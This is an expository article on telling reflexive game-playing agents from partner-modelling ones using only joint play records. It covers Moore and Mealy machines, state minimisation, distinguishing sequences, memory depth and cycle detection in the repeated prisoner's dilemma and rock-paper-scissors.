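# Telling Agents That React to Each Other from Agents That Model Each Other by Observation Alone

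## Reacting to another agent and having a model of it

Game theorists, psychologists and computer scientists often try to work out how agents make their choices from only a record of what the agents did. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why this is difficult. In each round, two players choose either to cooperate (C) or to defect (D), and defecting always scores higher in that round, whatever the other player does. Suppose that both players cooperate in every round. One cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did last. The other has a model of how its partner will respond, uses it to predict where each of its own options would lead, and chooses the best one, which in this case is to cooperate. After a hundred rounds, an observer has two identical records of a hundred Cs and cannot tell from them which player copies and which predicts.

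We assume that the observer has only the joint record, which lists all the agents' actions in each round. The copying player is a reflexive agent. It chooses its action by applying a fixed rule to its current state and what it last observed, and no part of it predicts the other agent. The predicting player is a partner-modelling agent. It predicts what the other agent will do and uses the prediction to choose its own action. This difference is internal to the agents, so the observer can't see it directly in the joint record.

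Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model as a function that takes part of an interaction's history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goals or its class of behaviour. One of the oldest examples in their survey is fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which each player estimates the other's strategy from the frequencies of its past actions. A player that picks the best reply to this estimate is a partner-modelling agent, even though its model only requires counting.

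The prediction must also affect the agent's choice. Albrecht and Stone mention tutoring systems that could model a chess player to point out weaknesses in the player's game, rather than to choose a move. If an agent predicted its partner very well but ignored those predictions, they would not show up in the joint record, and the agent would not count as partner-modelling.

A reflexive agent can have memory, so memory does not distinguish it from an agent that models others. Albrecht and Stone contrast an agent that acts only on its latest observation with one that tries to learn models of others and bases its decisions on them. Many agents fall between those two. A player who never forgives a defection must remember it, however long ago it happened, but need not predict anything, so it is still reflexive.

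### Three meanings of "model-based"

Calling the predicting player "model-based" could be confusing because the term already has two other uses, and an agent can be model-based in either sense without having a model of its partner.

In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook classification, a simple reflex agent acts only on what it currently perceives, as a thermostat does. A *model-based reflex agent* also keeps an internal state. At each step it updates that state from the old state, its last action and the new perception, using a description of how the world changes, and then acts on the rule that fits the updated state. The "model" is what lets the agent keep track of things it cannot currently see. A cleaning robot that tracks which rooms it has finished fits this description but has no model of any other agent, so it is a reflexive agent despite the name.

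In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, a model-based agent has a model of its environment. Given a situation and an action, the model predicts the likely next situation and reward, and the agent uses these predictions to compare courses of action before taking one. A model-free learner stores only how well its actions have turned out. Poole and Mackworth draw a similar line in *Acting with Reasoning*, a section of their AI textbook. They contrast an agent that finds a plan on a map, which helps even if the plan leaves many individual actions open, with a purely reactive system, which maps perceptions to actions and updates no beliefs.

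The question about the two cooperators concerns modelling another agent, which overlaps with planning in an environment. In a two-player repeated game, the environment contains only a fixed table of payoffs and the partner, so a planner that can predict what it will observe next has predicted its partner. It therefore counts as modelling its partner, even if its designer never thought of the partner as an agent. In a richer setting, such as a robot crossing a room with one other robot in it, an agent could have an excellent model of the floor and no model of the other robot.

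### The games and five strategies

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points when both cooperate and 1 point when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points in that round whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects), although both players prefer 3 each to 1 each.

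Five strategies for the repeated game come up often. The last column of the table shows each strategy's moves against a partner who plays C, D, D, C. Each entry lists five moves because a player can respond to the partner's fourth move only in the fifth round.

| Strategy | First round | Later rounds | Moves against C, D, D, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C C C C C |
| Always defect | D | D | D D D D D |
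| Tit-for-tat | C | The partner's last move | C C D D C |
| Grim trigger | C | C until the partner defects once, then D for ever | C C D D D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | Repeat own last move after a payoff of 5 or 3, change it after 1 or 0 | C C D C C |

The copying player is playing tit-for-tat. The predicting player has to consider future rounds, because a player who looked only at the current round would always defect. Suppose it predicts that its partner plays tit-for-tat, and that after every round there is a probability δ of another. If it cooperates now and in the next round, it expects 3 + 3δ points from the two. If it defects now and cooperates in the next round, it gets 5 now and 0 in the next round, after which the partner is back to cooperating. A single defection therefore gains nothing if δ is at least 2/3. Defecting for ever yields an expected 5 + δ/(1 − δ) points, against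 3/(1 − δ) for cooperating for ever, so it gains nothing if δ is at least 1/2. Steady cooperation is thus a best reply to tit-for-tat when δ is high enough.

Cooperating is not a best reply to every partner. If the predicting player had expected its partner to cooperate unconditionally, it would have defected from the first round, and the two columns would have looked quite different. So if the player is a predictor that maximises its points, a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation show that it did not expect unconditional cooperation. But this inference assumes that the player has a model, and only constrains what that model contains.

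Iterated rock-paper-scissors is a useful second game because predicting the opponent helps a player more directly. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock; a win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The value of a throw depends entirely on what the opponent throws in the same round, so a player with a habit can be beaten by anyone who notices it. Some of the five strategies carry over with small changes. Tit-for-tat becomes copying the opponent's last throw. Win-stay-lose-shift keeps a winning throw and changes a losing one, but its definition must also specify which throw it changes to and what it does after a tie.

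In both games, each action is one of two or three labelled moves and is recorded without error, so the observer does not have to work out which action an agent chose. In robot soccer, by contrast, an agent often cannot see another agent's choice of action directly and has to infer it from changes on the field. Albrecht and Stone leave that task out of their survey and assume that the modelling agent has some means of identifying actions.

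### Levels of reasoning

A partner-modelling agent may also account for its partner modelling it. Albrecht and Stone call this recursive reasoning, of the form "I believe that you believe that I believe". Game theorists usually divide this reasoning into numbered levels. A level-0 player does not reason about the other player and acts from habit or at random. A level-1 player predicts what a level-0 opponent will do and picks the best reply, and a level-2 player does the same for a level-1 opponent. Level-0 players are therefore reflexive agents, and players at all higher levels are partner-modelling agents.

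In rock-paper-scissors, a level-0 player might throw rock out of habit. A level-1 player expects rock and throws paper, a level-2 player expects paper and throws scissors, and a level-3 player expects scissors and throws rock, just as the level-0 player does. Because the game has only three throws, the pattern repeats every three levels, and an observer who sees rock cannot tell how much thought went into it.

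The same problem arises over many rounds. A player that always throws whatever beats its opponent's last throw can be built as a table with three entries: after rock throw paper, after paper throw scissors, after scissors throw rock. It can also be built as a level-1 player that expects its opponent to repeat its last throw and chooses the throw that beats it. If both versions start with the same throw, they will make the same throws in every round against every possible opponent. More generally, any deterministic planner with a finite memory can in principle be rewritten as a table of states and responses.

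### Strategies as machines

Such a table is a state machine. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) uses a kind called a Moore machine, which has a finite set of states *Q*, an initial state *q⁰*, an output function *λ* that assigns an action to each state, and a transition function *μ* that gives the next state from the current state and the latest observation, in this case the other player's move.

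Drawn in this form, tit-for-tat has two circles, labeled C and D, and starts at C. Two arrows leave each circle, one for each move the partner might make. The arrows for a cooperating partner lead to C, and those for a defecting partner lead to D. In each round the player makes the move written in its current circle, sees its partner's move and follows the matching arrow. In symbols, the states are *q*<sub>C</sub> and *q*<sub>D</sub>, the start is *q*<sub>C</sub>, and *μ*(*q*, *s*) = *q*<sub>*s*</sub> for either state *q* and either move *s*. Grim trigger has the same two circles, but both arrows from D lead back to D.

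In tit-for-tat, states and actions match one to one, so they are easy to confuse. They are easier to distinguish in another of Rubinstein's examples, a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects, punishes for three rounds whatever the partner does, and then returns to cooperating. This strategy needs at least four states, one for cooperating and three for punishing. The three punishing states all produce the move D and differ only in how many rounds of punishment remain, so an observer who sees a D cannot tell which of them the player is in.

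A Mealy machine attaches the action to the arrow instead of the circle, so the output depends on both the current state and the current input. In a game with simultaneous moves, the input has to be the partner's move from the previous round, because the current move is not yet visible. Tit-for-tat then needs only one circle, with two arrows that return to it, one for each input (C or D), and each arrow outputs the same move as its input. Only the opening move needs a separate instruction, because there is no input yet. The player behaves as before, but the number of states has fallen from two to one, so a count of states means little until one has specified the type of machine and when two machines count as the same.

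The choice of input matters in a similar way. Rubinstein's machines take in only the partner's move. *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (Nay and Gilligan, 2016) fits Moore machines to records of people's choices and lets the next state depend on the last moves of both players. If a player always does what its state prescribes, the extra input is redundant, because the player's own last move already follows from its state. The extra input matters when a player sometimes does the opposite, as people do.

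### Where the question comes from

The mathematician Edward Moore posed the question in its general form in his 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (gedanken-experiments are thought experiments). He asked what someone can find out about the inside of a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. Soon afterwards, Rabin and Scott worked with a simpler kind of machine that answers only yes or no, and they likewise treated their machines as "black boxes" with finitely many internal states.

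Game theorists took up the machines for a different reason. Aumann's *Survey of repeated games* (1981) suggested using finite automata to handle strategies in repeated games. Rubinstein, who credits Aumann with the idea, used them to represent how costly rules of behaviour are to operate. In his model, a player pays a very small fee for every state it maintains. He conceded that there is "an artificial element" in describing a player as a machine, but defended the choice by saying that no better-established tool was available. Rubinstein knows what is in each machine and asks which pairs of machines the players would settle on. An observer with a joint record has to infer the machines from the play, which is closer to Moore's problem.

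Moore's experimenter uses active observation, choosing each agent's inputs, for instance by taking the partner's seat or putting a scripted program in it. In passive observation, the observer only reads the record, and each agent's inputs are whatever the other agent happened to do. Those inputs may vary little. Nay and Gilligan point out that two tit-for-tat players who open with the same move will repeat it for the rest of the game, so neither shows how it would respond to anything else. They add that Fudenberg and colleagues deliberately put noise into the players' choices in experiments with people for this reason. That design is somewhere between active and passive observation, since the experimenters disturb the play without choosing particular moves.

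An active observer could take the place of each cooperator's partner and defect once. The copying player will defect in the next round. If the predicting player still believes that its partner copies, it will expect its own last cooperative move to be returned and will keep cooperating, so the two records will differ. But it may instead conclude from the defection that its partner always defects, and then it will defect in the same round as the copying player.

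## When two machines count as the same

Some behaviours have no finite machine that produces them. If a behaviour does have one, infinitely many others produce it too, because anyone can add circles to a machine's drawing without changing its moves. Tit-for-tat, for example, has already appeared here with two circles and with one. An observer who wants to recover "the" machine behind a player therefore needs to know when a machine exists and which differences between machines matter.

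### Which behaviours have a machine

For a deterministic player, a history is the list of moves its partner has made so far. The list leaves out the player's own moves because the partner's moves determine them. Two histories are equivalent if the player would act the same way after both, and would continue to do so if the same further partner moves were added to each.

Tit-for-tat has two classes of equivalent histories, those that end in D and all the rest, including the empty history before the first round. Grim trigger also has two, the histories without a defection and the histories with at least one. The classes of win-stay-lose-shift are harder to see because it is defined in terms of payoffs. It always gets 3 or 5 points when its partner cooperates, so it repeats its move, and 0 or 1 when its partner defects, so it changes. It therefore defects exactly when its partner has defected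 an odd number of times, and its two classes are the histories with an odd number of partner defections and those with an even number.

A finite machine exists exactly when the number of classes is finite. *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic* (Straubing and Weil, 2010) traces this approach to John Myhill and Anil Nerode, and the criterion is usually named after both. It originally applied to machines that only accept or reject a string. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, a 2026 post by Vardhan, a fellow of the Dovetail Research Fellowship, extends it to agents that act as they go.

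Write *f* for the function that turns a sequence of observations into a sequence of actions. Vardhan's theorem gives three conditions that a deterministic *f* must meet to come from a finite-state reactive agent, which is his name for a Mealy machine that takes one action per observation:

- *f*(*u*) has the same length as *u*, so there is one action for each observation.
- *f*(*u*) is the beginning of *f*(*uw*) for every continuation *w*, so no action depends on the future.
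- The observation histories fall into finitely many classes, so a finite memory is enough.

The conditions are also sufficient. An agent would break the second one if its first action depended on whether the whole sequence of observations had an even or odd length. In a repeated game, each player moves once per round and cannot see later rounds, so the first two conditions always hold and only the third excludes anything.

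The proof also shows how to build the machine. If a machine exists, two histories that lead it to the same state must be equivalent, because the machine then responds the same way to whatever comes next. So there are at most as many classes as states. Conversely, if the number of classes is finite, we can build a machine whose states are the classes, writing [*u*] for the class of history *u*. The machine starts in the class of the empty history. When it observes *o* in state [*u*], it moves to [*uo*] and takes the last action in *f*(*uo*).

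This works only if the result doesn't depend on which history represents the class. If *u* and *v* are equivalent, the agent acts identically after both, whatever follows, including any continuation that begins with *o*. So *uo* and *vo* are also equivalent, and the agent responds to *o* with the same action after *u* as after *v*. Induction over the rounds then shows that the machine reproduces *f*. No machine for *f* can have fewer states than there are classes, so this is the minimal machine.

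Vardhan attaches actions to transitions, as in a Mealy machine, so he compares two histories starting from the response to the next observation and leaves out the move already due. Tit-for-tat therefore has one class under his definition, but two under the definition above, which includes the move already due because a Moore machine attaches actions to states. Converting a Mealy machine into a Moore machine can require a separate copy of each state for each action, so it at most doubles the number of states in the prisoner's dilemma, which has two actions.

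Vardhan's example of an agent without finite memory reads a stream of 0s and 1s and outputs a 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is a perfect square. The equivalent in the prisoner's dilemma is a player that defects whenever the number of times its partner has defected is 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Suppose the partner has defected *i* times in one history and *j* times in another, where *i* is smaller. The gaps between squares keep growing, so some square *n*² at or above *i* is more than *j* − *i* below the next square. If the partner defects *n*² − *i* more times, the first count becomes *n*², while the second is past *n*² but short of the next square. The player therefore defects after the first history and cooperates after the second. With 3 and 5 defections, for example, one more defection gives 4 and 6. Every number of defections therefore has its own class, and a finite machine has too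 few states to distinguish them all.

Some more ordinary strategies also cannot be played by any finite machine. *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Gaffney, Harper and Knight, 2019) describes Go-By-Majority, which cooperates if its partner has cooperated at least half the time. The partner's surplus of cooperations can grow without limit, and the player has to track its size. Fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors also needs unlimited memory. After a long run of rocks, it throws paper until the opponent's scissors amount to more than half the rocks, so it must keep count of the rocks. Fictitious play models its partner, while Go-By-Majority and the square-counting player predict nothing, so the lack of a finite machine does not show which kind of agent one is observing. A record of play cannot prove that lack either, because a machine with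 enough states can match any of these players move for move for a hundred rounds.

### Merging redundant states

Suppose someone builds tit-for-tat with a memory of its partner's last two moves. It has four states, named with the older move first, and starts in CC.

| State | Action | Next state if the partner plays C | Next state if the partner plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | C | CC | CD |
| DC | C | CC | CD |
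| CD | D | DC | DD |
| DD | D | DC | DD |

The standard way to find redundant states is partition refinement, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes for both Moore and Mealy machines. It first groups states that have the same action. It then splits a group whenever some input sends two of its members into different groups, and repeats this until no more groups split. The states left in each group are equivalent and can be merged into one.

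Here, grouping the states by action gives {CC, DC} and {CD, DD}. If the partner cooperates, all four states lead to the first group, and if it defects, all four lead to the second. Neither group splits, so the procedure stops at two states. These form the ordinary tit-for-tat machine, since the older of the two remembered moves never affects the action.

Rubinstein's player that punishes a defection for three rounds illustrates the splitting. It has a cooperating state, K, and three punishing states, P1, P2 and P3, which it passes through in that order. Grouping the states by action gives {K} and {P1, P2, P3}. P3 leads back to K while the other two lead to more punishment, so P3 splits off. P1 and P2 then split because P1 leads to P2 and P2 leads to P3, which is now in a different group. Each state ends up in its own group, so all four are necessary.

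The textbook's example is a seven-state detector for the digit sequences 010 and 110 that reduces to four states. The two sequences differ only in their first digit, so the detector does not need to store that digit, and every pair of states that differ only in that digit can merge.

The procedure works because after *k* passes two states share a group exactly when no sequence of *k* or fewer inputs makes them act differently. Once a pass splits no group, no later pass will, so the groups are the equivalence classes. *Moore machines duality* (Peyrière, 2021) gives a different minimisation algorithm for Moore machines and an elementary proof that the smallest machine is unique except for the names of its states. One can therefore check whether two machines are equivalent by minimising both and seeing whether the results match after renaming the states. For Moore's version of partition refinement,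 *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) gives a worst-case running time that grows with the square of the number of states.

Each added state lowers the utility of Rubinstein's players, so they would have their own reason to merge the four-state tit-for-tat into the two-state one, which would win just as much.

### Telling two machines apart

If two machines are not equivalent, some sequence of partner moves makes them respond differently. This is called a distinguishing sequence, or often a separating sequence. The table shows how four of the strategies respond to short sequences, beginning with the opening move. It omits Always defect because the opening move alone distinguishes it from the other four.

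| Partner's moves | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | C C | C D | C D | C D |
| D, C | C C C | C D C | C D D | C D D |
| D, D | C C C | C D D | C D D | C D C |
| D, D, C | C C C C | C D D C | C D D D | C D C C |

A single defection by the partner separates always cooperate from tit-for-tat, but not tit-for-tat from grim trigger, since both respond by defecting. Tit-for-tat forgives and grim trigger never does, so separating them takes a defection followed by cooperation. Those two moves still don't separate grim trigger from win-stay-lose-shift, which requires a second defection. The three-move sequence D, D, C (defect, defect, cooperate) tells all four strategies apart, and no two-move sequence does.

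It also follows from Moore's work that if two states of an *n*-state machine are not equivalent, some sequence of at most *n* − 1 inputs separates them. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* adds that no smaller bound holds in general. Partition refinement shows why the length is limited. If any two states differ, the procedure starts with at least two groups. Every pass that splits a group adds at least one more and lengthens the sequences by one input, and there can never be more than *n* groups. By this argument, an observer who sees a Moore machine's current action before supplying any input needs at most *n* − 2 inputs. The three-round punisher needs the full *n* − 2, since it has four states and telling P1 from P2 takes two inputs, after which one player is still punishing and the other has returned to cooperating.

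The bound applies to two separate machines if they are treated as one machine containing the states of both. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger have four states between them, so telling them apart takes at most three inputs, or two if the observer sees the opening moves. The sequence D, C distinguishes them in two. Moore's partition refinement can also record the shortest distinguishing sequence for every pair of states, and *Minimal separating sequences for all pairs of states* presents a faster way to find these sequences. Engineers use them in conformance testing to check whether a device behaves as specified.

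The bound is useful only to someone who knows how many states the machines could have. A player could follow tit-for-tat for a thousand rounds and then defect forever, and no test of a thousand rounds or fewer would distinguish it from a player that always follows tit-for-tat. More generally, according to the encyclopedia, no algorithm can identify every Mealy machine by experiment if the number of its states is unknown.

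Some machines can also be tested only once. After a partner defects against grim trigger, nothing the partner does will bring cooperation back, so the experimenter cannot try a different sequence from the start. The theory therefore distinguishes simple experiments, which feed one sequence to one machine, from multiple experiments, which require several copies of the machine or a way to reset it. An experimenter can usually restart a program but cannot reset a person, who will remember a betrayal in the next game.

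### What equivalence leaves out

The names of states don't affect whether two machines are equivalent. Tit-for-tat is the same strategy whether its states are labeled C and D or "content" and "offended", and a label that suggests a feeling or belief is not evidence that the agent has one.

It also ignores states that the machine can never enter. If grim trigger had a third state in which it cooperated for ever, but no arrow led to that state, no partner's moves could put the machine there. *A Congruence-based Perspective on Automata Minimization Algorithms* (2019) describes Moore's algorithm as removing such states before it refines the partition. States that the machine could enter, but did not enter during the observed play, still count. In a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation, tit-for-tat never enters its D state, but one defection by its partner would take it there, so the state belongs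 to the minimal machine.

Finally, equivalence ignores how an agent works out its next state. Consider the predicting player introduced earlier, which cooperates because it expects its partner to copy it. Suppose that after any defection it concludes that its partner always defects, and never revises that conclusion. Its best reply is then to defect forever. Against every partner, it cooperates until the first defection and defects from then on, so it is equivalent to grim trigger. The two players have the same minimal machine, with two states and four transitions, even though only the predicting player reasons from a belief about its partner. An active observer could not tell them apart by their moves, even with unlimited time and any number of fresh copies.

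### Two machines feeding each other

So far the partner's moves have been an input that could take any value. In a real game they come from a second machine, whose inputs are the first player's moves. Connecting the two gives the joint machine. Its states are pairs (*q*₁, *q*₂), its output is the pair of actions *λ*₁(*q*₁) and *λ*₂(*q*₂), and in each round it moves as follows:

(*q*₁, *q*₂) → (*μ*₁(*q*₁, *λ*₂(*q*₂)), *μ*₂(*q*₂, *λ*₁(*q*₁)))

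Each player's next state depends on its own current state and the other's action. Two copies of tit-for-tat make a joint machine with four states. If both players open with C, the machine stays at (C, C) and never reaches the other three. If one opens with D instead, the machine alternates between (C, D) and (D, C).

The joint machine has no outside input, so only one arrow leaves each state and the starting pair of states determines the entire game. Two joint machines are therefore equivalent if they produce the same record from their starting states, a much weaker requirement than equivalence between players. For example, no two of always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift are equivalent, but all four open with C and keep cooperating with a cooperator. All sixteen ordered pairings of these strategies, including each strategy with itself, produce the same joint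 record, and their minimal joint machine has a single state, in which both players cooperate.

Defections in the record do not necessarily distinguish two machines. Against always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger both cooperate once and then defect in every later round, because their partner never makes the cooperative move that would separate them. Win-stay-lose-shift alternates between C and D against the same partner, so it differs from the other two in the third round.

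In rock-paper-scissors, the same joint record can even come from players who respond to each other and from players who do not. Suppose two players each throw whatever beats the other's last throw, and both open with rock. They both throw paper next, then scissors, then rock again. Two players who cycle through rock, paper and scissors without looking at the opponent would produce the same record. In both cases the joint machine has nine states, only three of which occur in play, and the transitions among those three are the same. An active observer could tell the two kinds of player apart by taking one of the seats and throwing rock twice in a row, since a player that reacts would then throw paper twice in a row.

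### Memory depth

We can measure how much a player remembers by its number of states or by how far back it has to look. Gaffney and colleagues define a strategy's memory depth as the smallest number of recent rounds in which both players' moves are enough to determine its next move. Tit-for-tat has depth one, and tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, has depth two. Go-By-Majority has infinite depth because a move from any earlier round might decide which move is in the majority.

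Because a player's own moves count, some strategies with long memories have a small depth. Grim trigger defects forever once its partner has defected, but its depth is only one because it defects exactly when either player defected in the previous round. Its own last move shows whether it was already punishing. Win-stay-lose-shift depends on whether its partner has defected an odd or an even number of times, and its own last move keeps track of this. The Axelrod library, a collection of prisoner's dilemma strategies in Python, has another example in Axelrod's *Strategy Archetypes*, a player that cooperates until its partner defects twice in a row and then defects forever. It has three states and depth two. All of this assumes that players never make mistakes. If grim trigger could cooperate by accident while in its punishing state, its last move would no longer reveal that state.

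A strategy with finite depth always has a finite machine, because only finitely many combinations of moves fit into a fixed number of rounds. The reverse is false, and Gaffney and colleagues show this with a machine of only two states. It is a Mealy machine, so each response depends on the state and the partner's latest move:

| State | If the partner cooperated | If the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
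| 1 | Cooperate, go to state 2 | Cooperate, stay in state 1 |
| 2 | Cooperate, go to state 1 | Defect, stay in state 2 |

The player tolerates a defection in state 1 and returns it in state 2. It switches states whenever the partner cooperates, but it cooperates in either state, so an observer cannot see the switch. After a long stretch of mutual cooperation, its response to a defection depends on whether the stretch had an odd or an even number of rounds. No fixed number of recent rounds is always enough to determine this, because the stretch may be longer. An observer with the record from the first round can always work out the state by counting, but one who starts watching mid-stretch cannot know it until the partner defects.

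Gaffney and colleagues detect this in general by looking for pairs of states that respond differently to some move but that recent play does not distinguish. Their algorithm draws a graph of how such pairs change from round to round. If a path to such a pair contains a loop, the ambiguity can last for any number of rounds and the depth is infinite. Here a round of mutual cooperation turns the pair (1, 2) into (2, 1), which is the same pair, so there is a loop immediately. They applied the algorithm to 17 strategies in the Axelrod library that are written as state machines, and 13 had infinite depth, including several with just two states.

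They prefer depth to the number of states as a measure of complexity because the number of states depends on how the machine is written. That is a good reason not to count the states of an arbitrary machine, but a weaker reason not to count those of the minimal machine, which is fixed once we choose between Moore and Mealy. The two measures also describe different properties. The two-state player needs very little memory, but no table of responses to the last *n* rounds can describe it, however large *n* is. An observer who sorted its moves by the previous five rounds would see it sometimes forgive a defection and sometimes return it in what looked like the same situation, and might well conclude that a deterministic player was choosing at random.

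## Recognising cycles in joint play

Two deterministic machines that play each other must eventually enter a cycle and stay in it, so an observer can look for that cycle in the joint record.

### Why play must repeat

Suppose one player's machine has *m* states and the other's has *n*. There are *mn* possible joint states, so at least two of the first *mn* + 1 rounds begin in the same one. Because the joint machine has no outside input, whatever followed the first visit to that state must also follow the second, including another return to it after the same number of rounds.

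The rounds before the first repeat of a joint state all have different joint states, so there are at most *mn* of them. They consist of an opening stretch, whose joint states never return, and one full pass through the cycle. Rubinstein calls the opening stretch the "introductory part". Its length plus the period of the cycle is therefore at most *mn*. If two players have two states each, they must be in their cycle by the fourth round, and the cycle can't be longer than four rounds.

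The period can be as long as *mn*, as when two players ignore each other and repeat fixed lists of two and three moves, but it is often much shorter. A player who remembers what both players did in the last five rounds may need 4⁵ = 1,024 states, and two such players have over a million pairs of states. But they both remember the same five rounds, so after five rounds only 1,024 of the pairs can occur. Similarly, each of the five strategies in the first section depends on at most the last round, so no two of them can have a cycle longer than four rounds.

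### Win-stay-lose-shift against tit-for-tat

The table shows how play between win-stay-lose-shift and tit-for-tat continues from each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Win-stay-lose-shift's move is listed first, so CD means that it cooperated and tit-for-tat defected.

| This round | Win-stay-lose-shift | Tit-for-tat | Next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | gets 3, repeats C | copies C | CC |
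| CD | gets 0, changes to D | copies C | DC |
| DC | gets 5, repeats D | copies D | DD |
| DD | gets 1, changes to C | copies D | CD |

Mutual cooperation leads back to itself, so two players who both open with C cooperate for ever. The other three outcomes form a cycle, from CD to DC to DD and back to CD. Play enters this cycle if either player opens with D or defects once by mistake during mutual cooperation. In the cycle each player earns 0 + 5 + 1 = 6 points every three rounds, or 2 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

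After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players alternate between CD and DC, a cycle of period two in which each earns 2.5 points a round. If the record starts at CD, a win-stay-lose-shift player paired with a tit-for-tat player also produces DC next. The two pairings first differ in the following round, when the two tit-for-tat players return to CD and both players in the mixed pair defect.

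### Comparing states and comparing moves

A programmer who runs both machines can see their states, and can find the cycle with a standard method usually credited to the computer scientist Robert Floyd. Two pointers start at round 1. One moves forward one round at a time and the other moves two, until both point to the same joint state. The distance between them grows by one round at every step, so once both are inside the cycle, it eventually reaches a multiple of the period and the states match. The slow pointer then goes back to round 1, and both advance one round at a time. They are still a multiple of the period apart, so their states first match when the slow pointer reaches the start of the cycle. Counting the rounds in one more trip round the cycle gives the period.

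The observer sees only moves, and different states can produce the same move. An example is Rubinstein's three-round punisher, with states K, P1, P2 and P3, playing against a tit-for-tat player that opens with D. In the table, the punisher comes first in each pair, and tit-for-tat's states are C and D.

| Round | Joint state | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K, D | CD |
| 2 | P1, C | DC |
| 3 | P2, D | DD |
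| 4 | P3, D | DD |
| 5 | K, D | CD |

Round 5 has the same joint state as round 1, so the period is four. If we apply Floyd's method to the states, the pointers first match after four steps, at rounds 5 and 9. If we apply it to the moves, they match after three steps, at rounds 4 and 7, because both players defect in both rounds. The number of steps should be a multiple of the period, so the observer would wrongly conclude that the period is three or one. Rounds 4 to 7 (DD, CD, DC, DD) even look like the three-round cycle that win-stay-lose-shift and tit-for-tat produce, but in round 8 both players defect again, whereas that cycle would return to CD.

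The same mistake is possible with cooperation. Axelrod's player that cooperates until its partner defects twice in a row has two states in which it cooperates. Against a partner that always defects, the record is CD, CD, then DD in every later round. An observer who took the repeated CD for a cycle would be proved wrong in the third round.

### How much repetition proves a cycle

A repeated block of moves can prove a cycle if the observer knows how large the machines could be. Suppose that neither player has more than *k* states and that the record contains the same block *k* times in a row. If a player is in the same state at the start of two copies, it will keep going through the states between them for as long as its partner repeats the block. If its states at the start of the *k* copies are all different, they are all the states it has, so it has played its part of the block from every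 state and will do so again from whichever comes next. In either case, it won't depart from the pattern unless its partner does so first. The same is true of the partner, so neither ever departs.

In general, fewer than *k* copies are not enough. A *k*-state player can cooperate for *k* − 1 rounds and then defect, so against a partner that always cooperates, it produces *k* − 1 copies of CC before the pattern breaks.

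The observer can sometimes do better with particular records. If win-stay-lose-shift and tit-for-tat produce CD, DC, DD, CD, and the observer knows that each has at most two states, those four rounds are enough to identify the cycle. Both players have made both moves, so each must have one state for cooperating and one for defecting. The observer can therefore infer the states from the moves and conclude that the fourth round has returned to the joint state of the first.

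If the joint machine has at most *mn* states, a record of 2*mn* − 1 rounds determines the rest of the game, even if the observer finds no repeated block. Suppose two such machines could both have produced the record. Treated as a single machine, they have at most 2*mn* states, so by the partition refinement bound in the previous section, if their moves ever differ, they differ within the first 2*mn* − 1 rounds. The required record is 7 rounds long for two players with two states each and 31 for two players with four, but over two million if each may have 1,024 states and the observer knows nothing else about them.

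Without a bound on the number of states, a finite record cannot prove that play has entered a cycle. For any record of *T* rounds, we can build two machines with *T* + 1 states each that ignore each other, play the recorded moves from a list, and then break any apparent cycle in round *T* + 1. A finite record also cannot rule out a future cycle, because all the recorded rounds might come before the cycle begins.

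Repetition is still evidence against random play. If two players flipped fair coins, the chance of seeing the same three-round block ten times in a row would be 1 in 4²⁷, or about 1 in 18 quadrillion, because the 27 rounds after the first block would all have to match it. The observer can therefore dismiss the coins, but dismissing a machine that counts to thirty and then changes its behaviour requires an assumption about which machines are likely.

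### What a cycle supports

If the observer has established a cycle, a deterministic joint machine can reproduce the whole game with no more states than there are rounds before the cycle and in one pass through it. In this sense a cycle supports deterministic play with bounded joint memory, but it does not show that each player is deterministic or has bounded memory. Go-By-Majority, which keeps an unlimited count of its partner's past moves, cooperates forever with a partner that always cooperates. So does a player that copies most defections but forgives some at random, because it never meets a defection. Mutual defection can be just as uninformative. Nay and Gilligan note that after a player's first defection against grim trigger, the data give little evidence of how that player would respond to cooperation.

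A cycle is also compatible with planning. The two rock-paper-scissors players in the previous section who went through the three throws together could each have been predicting that the other would repeat its last throw. *Contest for system observability as an infinitely repeated game* (2023) contains a more general argument about an attacker and a defender who each choose a best response to the other's latest action. If the attacker returns to an earlier action, the defender faces the same problem as before and, under the paper's assumptions, chooses the same reply. The attacker then faces its earlier problem again, so both players' actions repeat in a cycle. One repeated action can be enough to establish this cycle because each reply depends only on the other player's latest action.

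Rubinstein's players plan differently. Each chooses an entire machine to maximise its average payoff against the other's machine, and prefers fewer states when payoffs are equal. In his solution, neither player would want to switch machines at any point in the game. He proves that neither player then uses the same state twice within a cycle. Since neither keeps a state that it will stop using, the observer could infer the size of both machines from the cycle's period. He also proves that whenever one player changes its move, the other does too. The cycle of win-stay-lose-shift and tit-for-tat has neither property, because win-stay-lose-shift is in its defecting state for two rounds in a row, and only tit-for-tat changes its move between them. Rubinstein's theory could not explain that cycle, but some other kind of planner might produce it.

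Cycles persist even when one player can in effect predict the other. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) studies zero-sum games between a machine with *k* states and a much larger one with *m*. Play between any two such machines enters a cycle of length at most *km*. In one example, matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match. For large *k*, the larger machine can win almost every round of this game once it has somewhat more than 2<sup>*k*</sup> states.

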